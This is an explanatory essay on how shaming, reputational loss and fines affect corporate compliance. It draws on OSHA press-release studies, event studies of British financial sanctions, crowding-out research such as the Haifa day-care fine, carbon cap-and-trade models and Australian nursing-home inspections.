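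Employers improved at least as much on other hazards as on the kinds that the releases described. This is evidence against the explanation that they improved because the releases made OSHA look stricter than they had thought, since employers who were learning about the regulator's priorities should mainly have fixed the hazards described. In a small sample, the publicized workplaces also seemed to improve more than workplaces with nearly identical penalties and no publicity, although both had learned the same thing about OSHA's inspectors.

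Johnson thinks employers were more afraid of their workers. In areas with relatively strong unions, a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations at neighbouring workplaces. Where unions were weaker, he found no improvement. He also found almost no effect in states with right-to-work laws, which let workers refuse to pay union dues even when a union contract covers them. Workers who read about a dangerous factory nearby can demand changes at their own, but only if they have some bargaining power. This evidence is weaker than the main result because places with strong unions also differ in many other ways. Customers mattered in at least one case. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicized its violations.

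Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that employers disliked the releases, but that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with a fall in injuries. The cutoff largely addresses this objection, because those other influences should be about the same on either side of it. Foulke also complained that a company with many small violations could escape publicity while a company with one expensive violation could not. This criticism of the rule seems fair, and a different cutoff might fix the problem.

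Foulke's other doubt was whether the effect would last. In Johnson's data it lasted for all three years that he tracked, but OSHA was still issuing new releases throughout that time. The Trump administration later discontinued the policy. Foulke's doubt finds some support in Slovenia, which in 2012 adopted a policy of publishing the names of businesses and self-employed people with large tax debts. These debtors reduced their debts by 8.5 percent before the first list appeared, but 96 percent of the businesses on that list were also on the second, so the threat of exposure had worked better than exposure itself. Shaming also depends on people hearing about the violation. Johnson (2022), in slides for *Regulation by Shaming*, reported larger effects in areas with robust local newspapers, and the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that many local newspapers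 are struggling.

### What investors expect a scandal to cost

Share prices are another way to measure the cost of condemnation. A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn, so if they expect a scandal to drive away customers or make borrowing more expensive, the price should fall when the news breaks. Part of that fall reflects the fine and any compensation, and the rest is the reputational penalty, the loss a firm suffers because others trust it less.

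An event study estimates this penalty in two steps. The researcher first works out how much of the fall the rest of the market explains, using the company's past behaviour:

abnormal return = R − (a + bM)

R is the return on the company's shares, M is the return on the whole market, and a and b describe how the shares normally move with the market. She then subtracts what the company has to pay.

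Suppose a bank is worth 10 billion pounds and its shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market. Around the day a regulator announces that the bank misled its customers, its shares fall by 3 percent and the market falls by 0.5 percent. The market accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the bank's fall, and the other 2.4 points are worth 240 million pounds. If the bank must pay a fine of 15 million and compensation of 25 million, the remaining 200 million is the estimated reputational penalty.

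The subtraction is difficult, especially in the United States. Investors may hear first about an investigation, then about charges, a settlement and private lawsuits, and the researcher has to guess how much they expected the firm to pay at each stage. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studies a setting where this problem was much smaller. Between 2001 and early 2011, British financial regulators normally announced a case only when it was finished, and stated the fine and compensation at the same time. Private lawsuits rarely followed. The researchers started with 341 cases and were left with 40 after removing those that involved individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked beforehand or coincided with other news.

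On average, the reputational penalty was 1.41 percent of a company's market value, about nine times the average fine and about five times the fine and compensation together. Shareholders therefore lost much more than the fines, even if companies saw the fines as "just another cost of doing business", as *The Times* wrote in 2009.

The average combines two groups of cases with very different results. In 26 cases, the company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14, it had harmed people who did not trade with it, for example by failing to guard against money laundering.

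| | Harm to customers or investors | Third-party harm |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in market value | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational penalty | 2.31% | None detected |

Companies that harmed third parties paid larger fines on average (0.19 percent of market value, compared with 0.13 percent), but their shares did not fall. Armour and colleagues explain that a customer who learns that a bank cheats its customers has reason to expect worse treatment herself, but if she learns that it failed to check for money laundering, her own account is as good as before.

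The penalty was no larger for clearly profitable offences, such as mis-selling, than for offences like failing to protect customers' confidential information. This suggests that shareholders were not only reacting to the loss of profits from the forbidden activity. The sample of 40 is small, though, and the method measures what investors expect to lose, so it does not show whether the companies behaved better afterwards.

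Polluters are the standard example of firms that harm third parties. In 2005, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly studied the market's response to environmental violations, and in 2012 Karpoff surveyed the wider research on corporate misconduct. Citing that survey, van Erp reports that the market imposes a reputational penalty for accounting fraud but not for environmental offences. But Johnson cites evidence that BP's sales volumes and margins fell in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers, even though most of BP's customers had lost nothing in the spill. A shocking enough disaster can apparently make people punish a company for harming strangers, but few offences get that much attention.

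These results can be added to the deterrence formula for fines. If r is the reputational penalty, breaking a rule stops being profitable when

p × (f + r) > G

In the earlier example of a company with a one-in-ten chance of being caught, only a fine above 100 million dollars would deter it. If the scandal would also cost the company 60 million in lost trust, a fine of just over 40 million is enough. If the victims are third parties and r is zero, the fine must again exceed 100 million. In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo therefore argued that penalties should be much greater for third-party harm.

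A regulator cannot choose the reputational loss r, however. In the British cases, it bore no clear relation to the size of the fine, so it may not reflect how serious the offence was. This makes it an unreliable substitute for a penalty that the regulator can set.

### "Someone else will"

Managers often respond to public condemnation by saying that if they refused to do something harmful, a competitor would do it. Dewatripont and Tirole (2019) call this the replacement logic in *Incentives and Ethics*. Their examples include companies that sell weapons to dictatorships, banks that sell toxic products and doctors who overprescribe dangerous drugs.

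They model suppliers who care about profit and also about their effect on society. Each supplier maximizes

V = [f − c + α(w − w*)] × D

Here f is the fee, c is the cost of serving a client and D is the number of clients. The supplier's concern for ethics relative to profit is α. The benefit to society from serving each client is w, and w* is the benefit if a competitor serves that client instead.

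The term w − w* accounts for the excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway. A doctor who refuses to overprescribe opioids protects only the patients who stay with her. Those who leave get their pills from another doctor, so she loses their fees without helping them.

Suppose an insurer fixes the fee, and a doctor earns 40 dollars above cost on each patient. If she prescribes a little more strictly, her service becomes worth one dollar less to each patient. In a town with few doctors, she then loses 1 percent of her patients, which costs her 40 cents for every patient she had. In a town with many doctors, she loses 5 percent, which costs her 2 dollars for every patient she had. Equally conscientious doctors will therefore prescribe more freely in the town with many doctors. A higher fixed fee also makes doctors less strict, because they lose more money with each patient who leaves.

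The result changes if doctors set their own fees. Competition makes patients quicker to leave, but it also lowers fees, so doctors lose less money when a patient leaves. In the model these effects cancel out exactly. With the same figures, doctors would charge 100 dollars above cost in the first town and 20 in the second, and the small increase in strictness would cost them one dollar per patient in both. Competition therefore makes suppliers less ethical when they compete for clients at a fixed price, as many doctors do, but not necessarily otherwise.

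Market experiments suggest that the excuse affects real behaviour. Dewatripont and Tirole cite Falk and Szech (2017), who showed that people are more likely to act morally when they believe their own choice decides the outcome. Dewatripont and Tirole infer that organizations that want to be ethical should give their members individual responsibility. But they also cite Bartling and Özdemir (2017), who found that people rely on the excuse less when a strong social norm exists.

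This qualification matters for condemnation because public disapproval is one way a norm becomes strong. It is also a reason to condemn a practice throughout an industry rather than single out one firm. If campaigners shame one doctor into refusing opioids, some of her patients will go elsewhere, but they will have nowhere easier to go if all the doctors in town are made to care more about overprescribing. In the model, this means raising α for every supplier at once.

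The excuse that a competitor would make the sale anyway has two weaknesses. Competitors are rarely perfect replacements, so a refusal usually prevents some harm or at least delays it. The excuse also persuades only people who judge an act entirely by its consequences. Much moral condemnation rests on the view that some acts, such as arming a dictator, are wrong even if someone else would do them.

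### When blame should bite

Public condemnation should have the most effect on a well-known company whose victims are also its customers or workers, because they have their own reasons to respond and the company needs them. They must also be able to act. A worker who cannot bargain or a patient with only one hospital nearby may be angry but unable to put pressure on the employer or hospital. Even when they can act, the company needs a way to recover its standing and enough money to pay for the changes.

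The effect of condemnation also depends on how much profit is at stake. In an experiment that van Erp describes, researchers wrote to people in three American states who owed tax and told some of them that their neighbours would hear about the debt unless they paid. The threat made people who owed up to 2,500 dollars more likely to pay but had no effect on those who owed more. People with large debts may not have had the money, or they may have decided that avoiding embarrassment was not worth the money. A company can likewise decide that avoiding condemnation is not worth giving up a very profitable product.

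Tobacco and weapons companies already have a poor public image, so they have little reputation left to lose, and the people who do business with them care mainly about profit. A company's partners may even admire conduct that the public condemns. Research on Wall Street found that some clients took an investment bank's deviance as a sign of boldness.

Jennifer Jacquet (*Is Shame Necessary?*) would reserve shaming for cases where formal sanctions do not work, such as powerful companies operating in legal grey areas. This limit is sensible because shaming can punish the wrong target. But if such a company harms only people it does no business with, its customers and investors will usually have little reason to punish it. Blame would then have to work through its staff, its managers' consciences or a change in the law.

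## Do fines and payments weaken moral motives?

Some economists and psychologists argue that a fine, while giving people one more reason to behave well, can weaken the moral reasons they already had, so that they sometimes behave worse after the fine than before it. They call this effect crowding out. If it happens in companies, among managers and staff whose consciences already trouble them, reformers who put a price on harm may undo part of what condemnation achieves.

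### A fine has two effects

Suppose a parent is tempted to collect her child late from day care. Avoiding the guilt of keeping the teacher waiting is worth 20 shekels to her, and avoiding the nuisance of hurrying across town is worth 15, so she hurries. Then the centre introduces a fine of 10 shekels for lateness. If she would still feel just as guilty, being on time is now worth 30 shekels to her. But if she decides that the fine makes up for keeping the teacher waiting, being on time is worth only 10, and she stops hurrying.

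Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, express this in a general model. In simplified form, the cost of misbehaving is

f + v × (1 − c − kf)

where f is the fine and v is the strength of the moral motive before there was any fine, measured in money. The share of that motive that disappears as soon as a fine exists is c, and k is the further share that disappears with each extra shekel. Introducing the fine therefore changes the cost of misbehaving by

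f − v × (c + kf)

The first term is the price effect and the second is the damage to the moral motive. For the parent who loses all her guilt, v is 20, c is 1 and k is zero, so the change is 10 − 20 = −10. Economists have usually assumed that c and k are both zero. They can also be negative, which means the fine strengthens the moral motive. Economists call this crowding in.

Crowding out does not always make a fine backfire. If the parent had lost only a quarter of her guilt, being late would have cost her 25 shekels, still more than the original 20. A fine of 40 would get her there on time even if she felt no guilt at all.

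Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reanalyse an experiment in which 192 German students contributed to a common fund. A player who cared only about money would have put in 25 units, but the students put in 37 on average. When the experimenters offered a large bonus to the highest contributor, such a player would have put in 50, and the students put in 53. The bonus raised contributions, but the amount that students gave beyond their own interest fell from 12 units to 3.

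### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four, and if a parent was late, a teacher had to stay behind. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then had six randomly chosen centres post notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

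The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter would have cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The table shows the average weekly number of late arrivals per centre, calculated from Gneezy and Rustichini's counts.

| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (before the fine) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 (fine in force) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
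| 9–16 (fine in force) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 (fine withdrawn) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled in the centres with the fine and hardly changed in the others. It stayed high after the fine ended.

One moral explanation that Gneezy and Rustichini offer is that parents may at first have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they should not take advantage of. Once there was a fine for lateness, they could buy as much of that time as they liked with a clear conscience. But this doesn't explain why they were still late after the fine was removed. To account for that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another rule of behaviour, "Once a commodity, always a commodity".

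Their other main explanation concerns what parents expected the owner to do, and involves no moral motive. The contract did not specify a penalty for coming late, so a cautious parent might have worried that the owner would eventually expel her child. When the owner responded with a 10-shekel fine, parents concluded that she would do nothing worse, and withdrawing the fine gave them no reason to change their minds. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation, but this one more easily accounts for the last four weeks. The most famous example of crowding out may therefore be a case of selfish people learning that they had little to fear. A regulator who begins with a small fine may likewise lead companies to conclude that they will face nothing worse.

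Later research also casts doubt on how general the result is. In *Is a fine still a price?* (2020), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues presented people in an online survey with the day-care situation and a story about reporting income for tax. In both cases, people said they would comply more when there was a fine, and returned to their earlier answers once it ended. The researchers found very little sign that fines had weakened social motives. However, the survey respondents didn't have a real teacher waiting for them, so the original finding may still be correct for the Haifa day-care centers.

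A French town got the opposite result with real parents. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had no unfined centres for comparison, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Fewer than 1 percent of pickups were late even before the fine, which suggests these parents already had a strong sense of duty that a fine could have damaged.

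Deschamps and Pénin attribute the fine's success to its design. Officials consulted parents beforehand and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The amount rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. This success fits both explanations of the Haifa result, because the town kept reminding parents that lateness was wrong and parents knew they could face a worse penalty than the fine.

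### Which way the effect goes

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 economic experiments with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. Incentives and moral motives reinforced each other in 31 percent of the experiments, but incentives more often weakened moral motives. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes looked for explanations of this weakening. The percentages below overlap because some experiments fit several explanations.

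- In 49 percent of the experiments, the incentive may have made the situation look like a market, where people think it is acceptable to look after themselves.
- In 29 percent, people may have learned something unwelcome about whoever set the incentive, such as that he was greedy or did not trust them.
- In 25 percent, people may have resented an attempt to control them.
- In 18 percent, the incentive may have changed what people learned to value, so that the effect could outlast it.

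These figures do not show how common crowding out is in ordinary life, because the experimenters mostly chose situations in which people had a moral motive that fines or payments could weaken, such as sharing money or contributing to a common fund.

The effect of a fine depends greatly on the apparent intentions of the person imposing it. In one experiment, an investor handed money to a trustee, who decided how much to give back. The investor could ask for a particular amount and threaten a fine if the trustee returned less. When investors demanded most of the gains, trustees who faced the threat returned 22 percent of what they could have kept, while trustees whose investor had chosen not to threaten them returned 60 percent. When the demand left trustees with at least half of the gains, the threat made little difference. The investor's apparent greed may not fully explain these results,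 since a selfish trustee would also rather pay the fine than meet a very large demand.

People respond much better to punishment from someone who gains nothing from it. In other experiments, players could spend their own money to fine people who had contributed too little to the group. The offenders then contributed more, even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups so that the punisher could not benefit. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that the offenders recognized the fine as sincere disapproval and felt ashamed.

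Explaining the reason for a charge can also help preserve moral motives. In 2002, Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic shopping bags after a large publicity campaign, and use of the bags fell by 94 percent within two weeks. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes contrast this with the Haifa daycare fine, where nobody gave parents a reason for the fine and few people saw who came late. These differences may have mattered, but switching to reusable bags is also much easier than leaving work early.

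If a fine works mainly as a message, its size should matter less. When Colombian fishermen played a common-fund game, a fine raised contributions, but a high fine raised them no more than a low one. Turnout fell significantly when Switzerland abolished a negligible fine for not voting, although making it easier to vote by post had no effect. In Scholz's review, the size of workplace-safety penalties also made little difference, though this may have more to do with managers' attention than with their consciences.

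Crowding out may justify either smaller or larger fines. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare the regulator to a doctor who discovers that a drug is weaker than he thought, and who may either stop prescribing it or prescribe a larger dose. If a fine destroys some goodwill, more harm remains to prevent, so a higher fine may be worthwhile even though each dollar of it achieves less.

A larger fine or payment works only on conduct that someone can measure. In December 2001, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year. Firefighters responded by calling in sick ten times as often at Christmas and New Year, and the commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses. The following year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Bowles suspects that a heavier penalty would have stopped the false sick calls but doubts that it would have motivated bravery or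 the subtler parts of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom identified the same difficulty in paying teachers by test scores.

### Prices, sanctions and messages

The parents in Haifa treated the fine as a price. Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something legal, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something illegal.

A charge and a penalty raise costs differently. Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant. If the government charges $1,000 a tonne, the 101st tonne costs the factory the same as the 100th. If the government forbids anything over 100 tonnes, with a penalty of $500,000, the 101st tonne costs $500,000. As the educational website Living Economics summarizes the argument, this jump reinforces most people's tendency to obey a reasonable law, so choosing the right standard may matter more than choosing the right penalty.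 A factory that would gain $50,000 by exceeding the limit still complies if the regulator mistakenly sets the penalty at $400,000, but if she mistakenly sets the charge at $800 a tonne, factories have less reason to cut their emissions.

Prices are better when compliance costs vary widely, because a factory that can cut its emissions cheaply will cut them a lot, while one that can't will pay for them instead.

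Even when a payment is called a fine, a company can still treat it as a price by multiplying the penalty by the chance of detection, as Becker's model assumes. This is harder when penalties rise with each offence, or when the regulator can withdraw a licence, because the company then cannot buy the right to continue for a fixed sum.

Companies and citizens may also draw conclusions from the size of a penalty. In *Laws and Norms*, Bénabou and Tirole (2026) analyse cases where lawmakers know more than the public about how harmful an act is or how willing people are to behave well. Suppose a government triples the fine for dumping chemical waste. Managers might infer that the waste is more dangerous than they had thought, which would make dumping it more shameful. Or they might infer that many of their competitors do it, which would make it seem normal. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that lawmakers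 should set tougher penalties when people will learn about the harm from them, and softer ones when people will learn how unwilling others are to do their part.

A regulator can influence which conclusion people draw through the reasons she publishes for a penalty. Managers are more likely to draw the first conclusion if she announces a higher fine with evidence of poisoned wells, but she risks encouraging the second if she announces it with a complaint that the whole industry is cheating.

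### Do companies have a motive to lose?

Most of this evidence concerns individuals spending or losing their own money. If a company only weighs costs and benefits, as in Becker's model, it has no moral motive for a fine to weaken, so v is zero and the fine has its full effect. Managers and staff have consciences, but shareholders usually bear the cost of a corporate fine, so a plant manager may not feel that it discharges her own obligation to the people who breathe the smoke. The Haifa result therefore doesn't transfer easily to companies, though organizations can also react badly to fines. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes mention a case in Norway where fines intended to shorten hospital stays made them longer.

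*How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance* (Sooy, 2016) provides more direct evidence about managers. Between 2012 and 2014, the US Securities and Exchange Commission resolved about 90 percent of its enforcement actions through settlements in which the accused accepted a penalty without admitting or denying fault. The agency's leaders said this allowed them to pursue more cases, while critics said it turned penalties into a cost of business.

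Sooy gave 480 experienced participants one of two stories. In one, a plant manager had to decide how much to run expensive pollution controls. In the other, a financial manager had to decide whether to disclose bad news to investors before a share sale. Participants could break the rule, comply at the minimum level or comply fully, and each step up cost their character more money. Sooy varied three features of the penalty that they would face for a violation:

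- whether the settlement included an admission of fault
- whether the fine was larger or smaller than the gain from breaking the rule
- whether the penalty fell on the manager or the firm

Managers who faced a personal penalty were more likely to see the decision as an ethical one if they would also have to admit fault. They complied more often, and more of them went beyond the minimum. When the penalty fell on the firm, even without an admission of fault, participants were more likely to see an ethical question than those who faced only a personal fine, perhaps because a fine on the firm would hurt their colleagues. Adding an admission by the firm made no difference to whether they saw an ethical question or to their compliance.

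If this holds outside the experiment, a regulator who spends months getting a company to admit wrongdoing may gain little unless she also names the responsible manager. She would still have to weigh the gain from naming managers against the other cases her staff could have pursued, because managers will fight harder against a personal admission than against a payment by their employer, and each contested case takes up staff time.

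The results were stronger among participants who scored high on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Sooy cites research suggesting that these traits are more common among senior executives than in the general population. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to influence executives, but it makes the results harder to attribute to moral motives, because people with these traits may have cared more about their own standing than about the harm.

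Sooy's participants each made a decision alone, about an imaginary firm. In a real company, the decision to run a filter less often might involve an engineer, a plant manager, a finance director and a lawyer, and each can leave the moral question to somebody else. Companies also choose whom to promote, so over several years a system of fines could change who makes the decisions, an effect that a single experimental session can't capture. Researchers can't be sure that people would do what they say they would, particularly when their own bonus or job is at stake.

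Experiments with real money have similar limits. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that when experimenters give people money and let them share it with a stranger, more than 60 percent give something away, but nobody would expect the same proportion to hand cash to a passer-by. Such experiments are still informative. Brazilian shrimp fishermen who were more cooperative and patient in experimental games also cut larger holes in their traps, which let young shrimp escape and preserved the stock for everyone. But each fisherman decides how to cut his own traps, so even this result is weak evidence about decisions that pass through a company hierarchy.

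A convincing test would require a regulator to randomly assign different penalties to real companies, then measure both the harm they caused and their managers' motives. The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat came close to the random assignment, but it tested auditors' incentives and didn't measure motives. For now, the risk that fines will crowd out moral motives seems greatest when the fine is small and the people who receive it already care about doing the job well. The risk is probably minor when a firm that profited from harm receives a heavy fine.

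### When a rule makes restraint pointless

A rule can also leave people's moral motives intact but prevent those motives from achieving anything. *How to Regulate Carbon Emissions with Climate-conscious Consumers* (Herweg and Schmidt, 2022) compares a carbon tax, where the government sets a price for each tonne emitted, with cap-and-trade, where it issues a fixed number of permits that companies buy and sell.

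Suppose the government issues permits to emit 100 million tonnes, and some conscientious households use less electricity, avoiding a million tonnes of emissions. Their power company needs fewer permits, so the price of permits falls until other companies buy the spare ones and emit the million tonnes instead. Total emissions are still 100 million tonnes. Under a tax, the price stays the same and total emissions fall by a million tonnes. With a cap, then, it is true that someone else will cause the harm if the households don't, an excuse that Dewatripont and Tirole call the replacement logic.

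In Herweg and Schmidt's model, people who use less energy under a cap only make permits cheaper for everyone else. People who care about consequences understand this and stop making an effort, while people who act from duty carry on. Conscientious consumers could also buy permits and destroy them, but Herweg and Schmidt assume that voters will not tolerate a carbon price above a certain level. The government therefore issues extra permits to keep the price down, and these replace the ones that consumers destroy. Consumers who feel good about destroying permits also use more energy, so total emissions end up higher.

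If politics did not limit the price of pollution, either a tax or a cap could achieve the best possible outcome, and voluntary effort would matter much less. The choice between them affects moral behaviour mainly when the government cannot make pollution as expensive as it should be.

The model covers consumers, but Herweg and Schmidt argue that a cap would also waste the voluntary efforts of companies and local governments. A company that promises to become carbon neutral reduces total emissions under a tax, but under a fixed cap it mostly frees up permits for its competitors. Campaigners in a country with a cap would therefore do better to demand fewer permits than to shame individual polluters into emitting less.

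## What has worked on hospitals, nursing homes and insurers?

Nursing homes are a good place to study how organizations react to criticism and penalties, because inspectors repeatedly grade them against common standards. Managers also meet the inspectors in person, so researchers can compare what happens after respectful and contemptuous rebukes.

### Three kinds of inspector

*Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), by Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite, compared three groups of nursing home inspection teams in Australia, sorted by the attitudes inspectors expressed in interviews. Some teams believed in reintegrative shaming, which condemns the act but lets the offender regain respect. Others thought inspectors should be tolerant and understanding when a home broke the rules. The third group took a stigmatizing view of homes that broke the rules.

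Compliance rose significantly at homes visited by reintegrative teams and fell by about the same amount at homes visited by stigmatizing teams. The change at homes visited by tolerant teams was somewhere in between. Disapproval apparently helped, but only when it came with respect. If kindness alone had caused the improvement, the tolerant teams should have done at least as well as the reintegrative ones.

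A regulator with equal numbers of respectful and contemptuous inspectors might see no average change in nursing homes and wrongly conclude that criticism has no effect.

Reintegrative shaming also brought more improvement where the inspectors and the home had ties, and none where they did not. This fits van Erp's argument that shaming works best in a community whose members agree that the conduct is harmful and care what the others think of them. But it limits how far the study's results can be generalized, because many regulators have never met the managers of the companies they regulate.

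Makkai and Braithwaite did not assign teams to homes at random. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007), a book on the wider project, reports that the researchers were unable to run randomized trials. The direction of cause is therefore uncertain. For example, if one district's homes are losing experienced nurses, compliance will probably fall whoever inspects them, and inspectors who keep finding neglected residents may become contemptuous of the managers.

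A companion study, *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite 1994), found that inspectors treated homes with more distrust when the homes were untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care, and that compliance improved where there was a perception of trust. Distrust may have made some homes worse, but some of it was probably a sensible response to homes that were already getting worse. Sorting teams by their general attitudes, instead of by how they treated each home, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

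Harris (2006), in *Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice*, judged the nursing-home study to be probably the strongest support then available for reintegrative shaming theory. Tests after that study, mostly on individuals, gave mixed results. Hay (2001) found that teenagers whose parents used reintegrative discipline expected to commit fewer offences, but the effect disappeared once he accounted for how close the teenagers were to their parents. In the nursing homes, too, it is hard to separate the effect of a respectful rebuke from that of the underlying relationship.

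Harris's own research shows that stigma is hard to remove from a procedure. Researchers in Canberra randomly assigned drink-drivers to go to court or to be offered a conference, where offenders discuss the harm with the people it affects. Harris analysed interviews with 720 of the drivers. Those who attended conferences reported more reintegration than those who went to court, as the organizers had intended, but no less stigmatization. Managers may likewise feel stigmatized even when an inspectorate trains its staff to be respectful.

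### What the ratings missed

The nursing-home study measured compliance using inspectors' ratings, and an inspector's attitude might affect the grade she gives as well as the care she inspects. The study had unusually good evidence against such bias in the grades. Separate raters' compliance scores matched closely, with reliabilities of 0.93 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The official ratings correlated at 0.88 with the homes' self-assessments.

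Inspectors can agree with one another and still be wrong if they all miss the same evidence. One Australian standard required that residents be as free as possible from pain, and inspectors passed 94 percent of homes on it, the second-highest rate for any standard. Braithwaite and colleagues believed they had seen residents in needless pain during the same period. The Australian inspectors paid less attention than American inspectors to asking residents about pain, checking whether staff noticed the symptoms, reading the records and watching treatments.

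Inspectors who treat nursing homes with respect still need to know where to look for problems. Australian inspectors generally had a friendlier relationship with homes than American inspectors, who worked in a more adversarial system. Yet the researchers considered American inspection of pain management clearly superior in the 1980s and 1990s.

Braithwaite and colleagues describe a 2005 inspection of an Australian nursing home. On a planned half-day visit, the inspector noticed an old dressing, curling at the edges, on a resident who said that the wound hurt and that no nurse had checked it. Without mentioning this, the inspector asked the nurse in charge how she kept track of wounds. The nurse said she used the incident reports, but this wound was not in them. The inspector found one other resident with a wound, whose care plan did not mention it. She did not think two cases established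 a pattern, so she looked for residents with wounds who had recently died. She found one, and the home had failed to track that wound in its records too.

The nurse protested that the care was good and only the paperwork was poor, but by then the inspector had enough evidence to answer her. If the inspector had criticized her based on the first dressing alone, the problem would have been easier to dismiss as an accident, and she could reasonably have resented the criticism.

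### Would fines have worked better?

Braithwaite and Makkai also tested whether the threat of punishment improved compliance. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, they interviewed the chief executives of 410 small nursing-home organizations about the risks of breaking the rules. They found partial support for the idea that executives complied more when they thought detection was likely. Executives who thought punishment was likely, or expected it to be severe, complied no better.

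Makkai and Braithwaite followed up in *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (1994) with data on homes inspected between 1988 and 1990 in four large Australian cities. They again found partial evidence that compliance was better where chief executives expected detection. By the time of *Procedural Justice* (1996), a further study of Australian nursing homes, they had concluded that a model based on expected costs and benefits could not generally explain compliance in the industry.

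The result for detection is hard to explain if only fines matter. Suppose a home saves $50,000 a year by leaving the night shift one nurse short, and the penalty is $5,000. By Becker's reasoning, the director should leave the shift short even if she is certain that inspectors will notice. If the prospect of detection still makes her hire the nurse, something besides the fine must be influencing her. She may be embarrassed to face the inspectors, or their visit may alert her to the problem, as Scholz suggested of American workplaces.

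These studies don't show that large penalties would fail. Australian regulators had only a narrow range of sanctions, so executives had little experience of severe ones. The studies also rely on executives' beliefs about their risks, and a careful manager may both comply more and worry more about inspectors.

American penalties can be much larger. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Patrick Schumacher on the Role Of Civil Monetary Penalties*, Schumacher, who wrote a report on nursing-home fines, mentions a home that was fined $600,000 for failing to protect residents during the Covid-19 pandemic. Regulators penalized 3,745 homes in 2023, about a quarter of those in the federal programmes. But Schumacher said it was hard to tell which enforcement actions worked, and suggested asking administrators and regulators. Counting fines can't show whether enforcement works, since a rise might reflect stricter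 inspectors or worse care.

### Friends in the industry

Reintegrative shaming worked only where inspectors had some link to the nursing home, yet people who worry about lax regulation usually want inspectors to be independent of the industry. An inspector who used to work in the industry, or hopes to, might go easy on former colleagues or future employers.

Makkai and Braithwaite examined whether ties to the industry made inspectors more lenient, using data from 173 Australian inspectors and the 410 nursing homes they inspected. Inspectors who had worked in the industry, including those who had run a nursing home or been second in command, rated homes as strictly as other inspectors did. Those who planned to move into the industry were no more lenient. The researchers concluded in 1992 that regulators had little to gain from avoiding recruits with industry experience.

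By 2007, Braithwaite and colleagues were less confident. Nursing-home chains had created many more jobs for people who knew how to satisfy an inspector, and these jobs paid far better than the regulator did. The researchers had begun to suspect that some inspectors were softening their decisions to protect their chances of getting one of these jobs. They had no new statistical evidence for this, but the earlier result came from a time when inspectors had much less money to gain by moving to the industry.

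Inspectors also need their superiors' support. The tougher Australian inspectors were more likely to leave, and one very capable nurse complained when she left that the authorities worried about fairness to nursing homes but very little about fairness to residents. In her experience, the "process takes so long that the person is often dead" before anyone addressed the violation.

Political pressure was more open in the United States. An Ohio regulator told researchers that the state would not close a home owned by a major donor to the governor's campaign, though it might get him to make improvements. In Chicago, a nursing-home owner responded to an inspection by bringing in his state representative, and the next day his state senator. Larger fines would not help much where officials are afraid to impose them.

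### Goals that anyone can meet

A regulator can avoid some of these confrontations by asking nursing homes to set goals and document their progress. Braithwaite and colleagues found that homes often produced the documents without improving care. They call this ritualism. It is close to gaming, except that the people doing it may sincerely believe they are doing their job by completing the paperwork.

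An earlier round of enforcement had required one American nursing home to write goals into its residents' care plans. One resident's goal was to keep food out of her purse on three days out of seven. Another was supposed to control his "upset and demanding behavior" twice a day. The home could report success on both goals while neglecting almost everything that mattered. The researchers saw a rat there, and a resident whose heart had stopped died after staff waited for an ambulance instead of trying to revive him.

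The inspectors thought the home should probably close, but they responded weakly because a lawyer for another home had recently put them through a gruelling cross-examination and they did not want to face another. This case is the strongest argument for severe penalties and for publicly condemning the owners. A home that will not train its staff to revive people has little claim to gentle persuasion, and its residents cannot wait for persuasion to work.

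Australia tried to prevent empty paperwork by requiring nursing homes to show evidence that their results were improving. Homes now had to produce the figures themselves, and inspectors examined the figures and the systems behind them. Many homes responded with lists of small repairs, such as fixing a loose handrail, which were useful but did not prevent similar faults. Others supplied hasty surveys in which every resident reported being happy.

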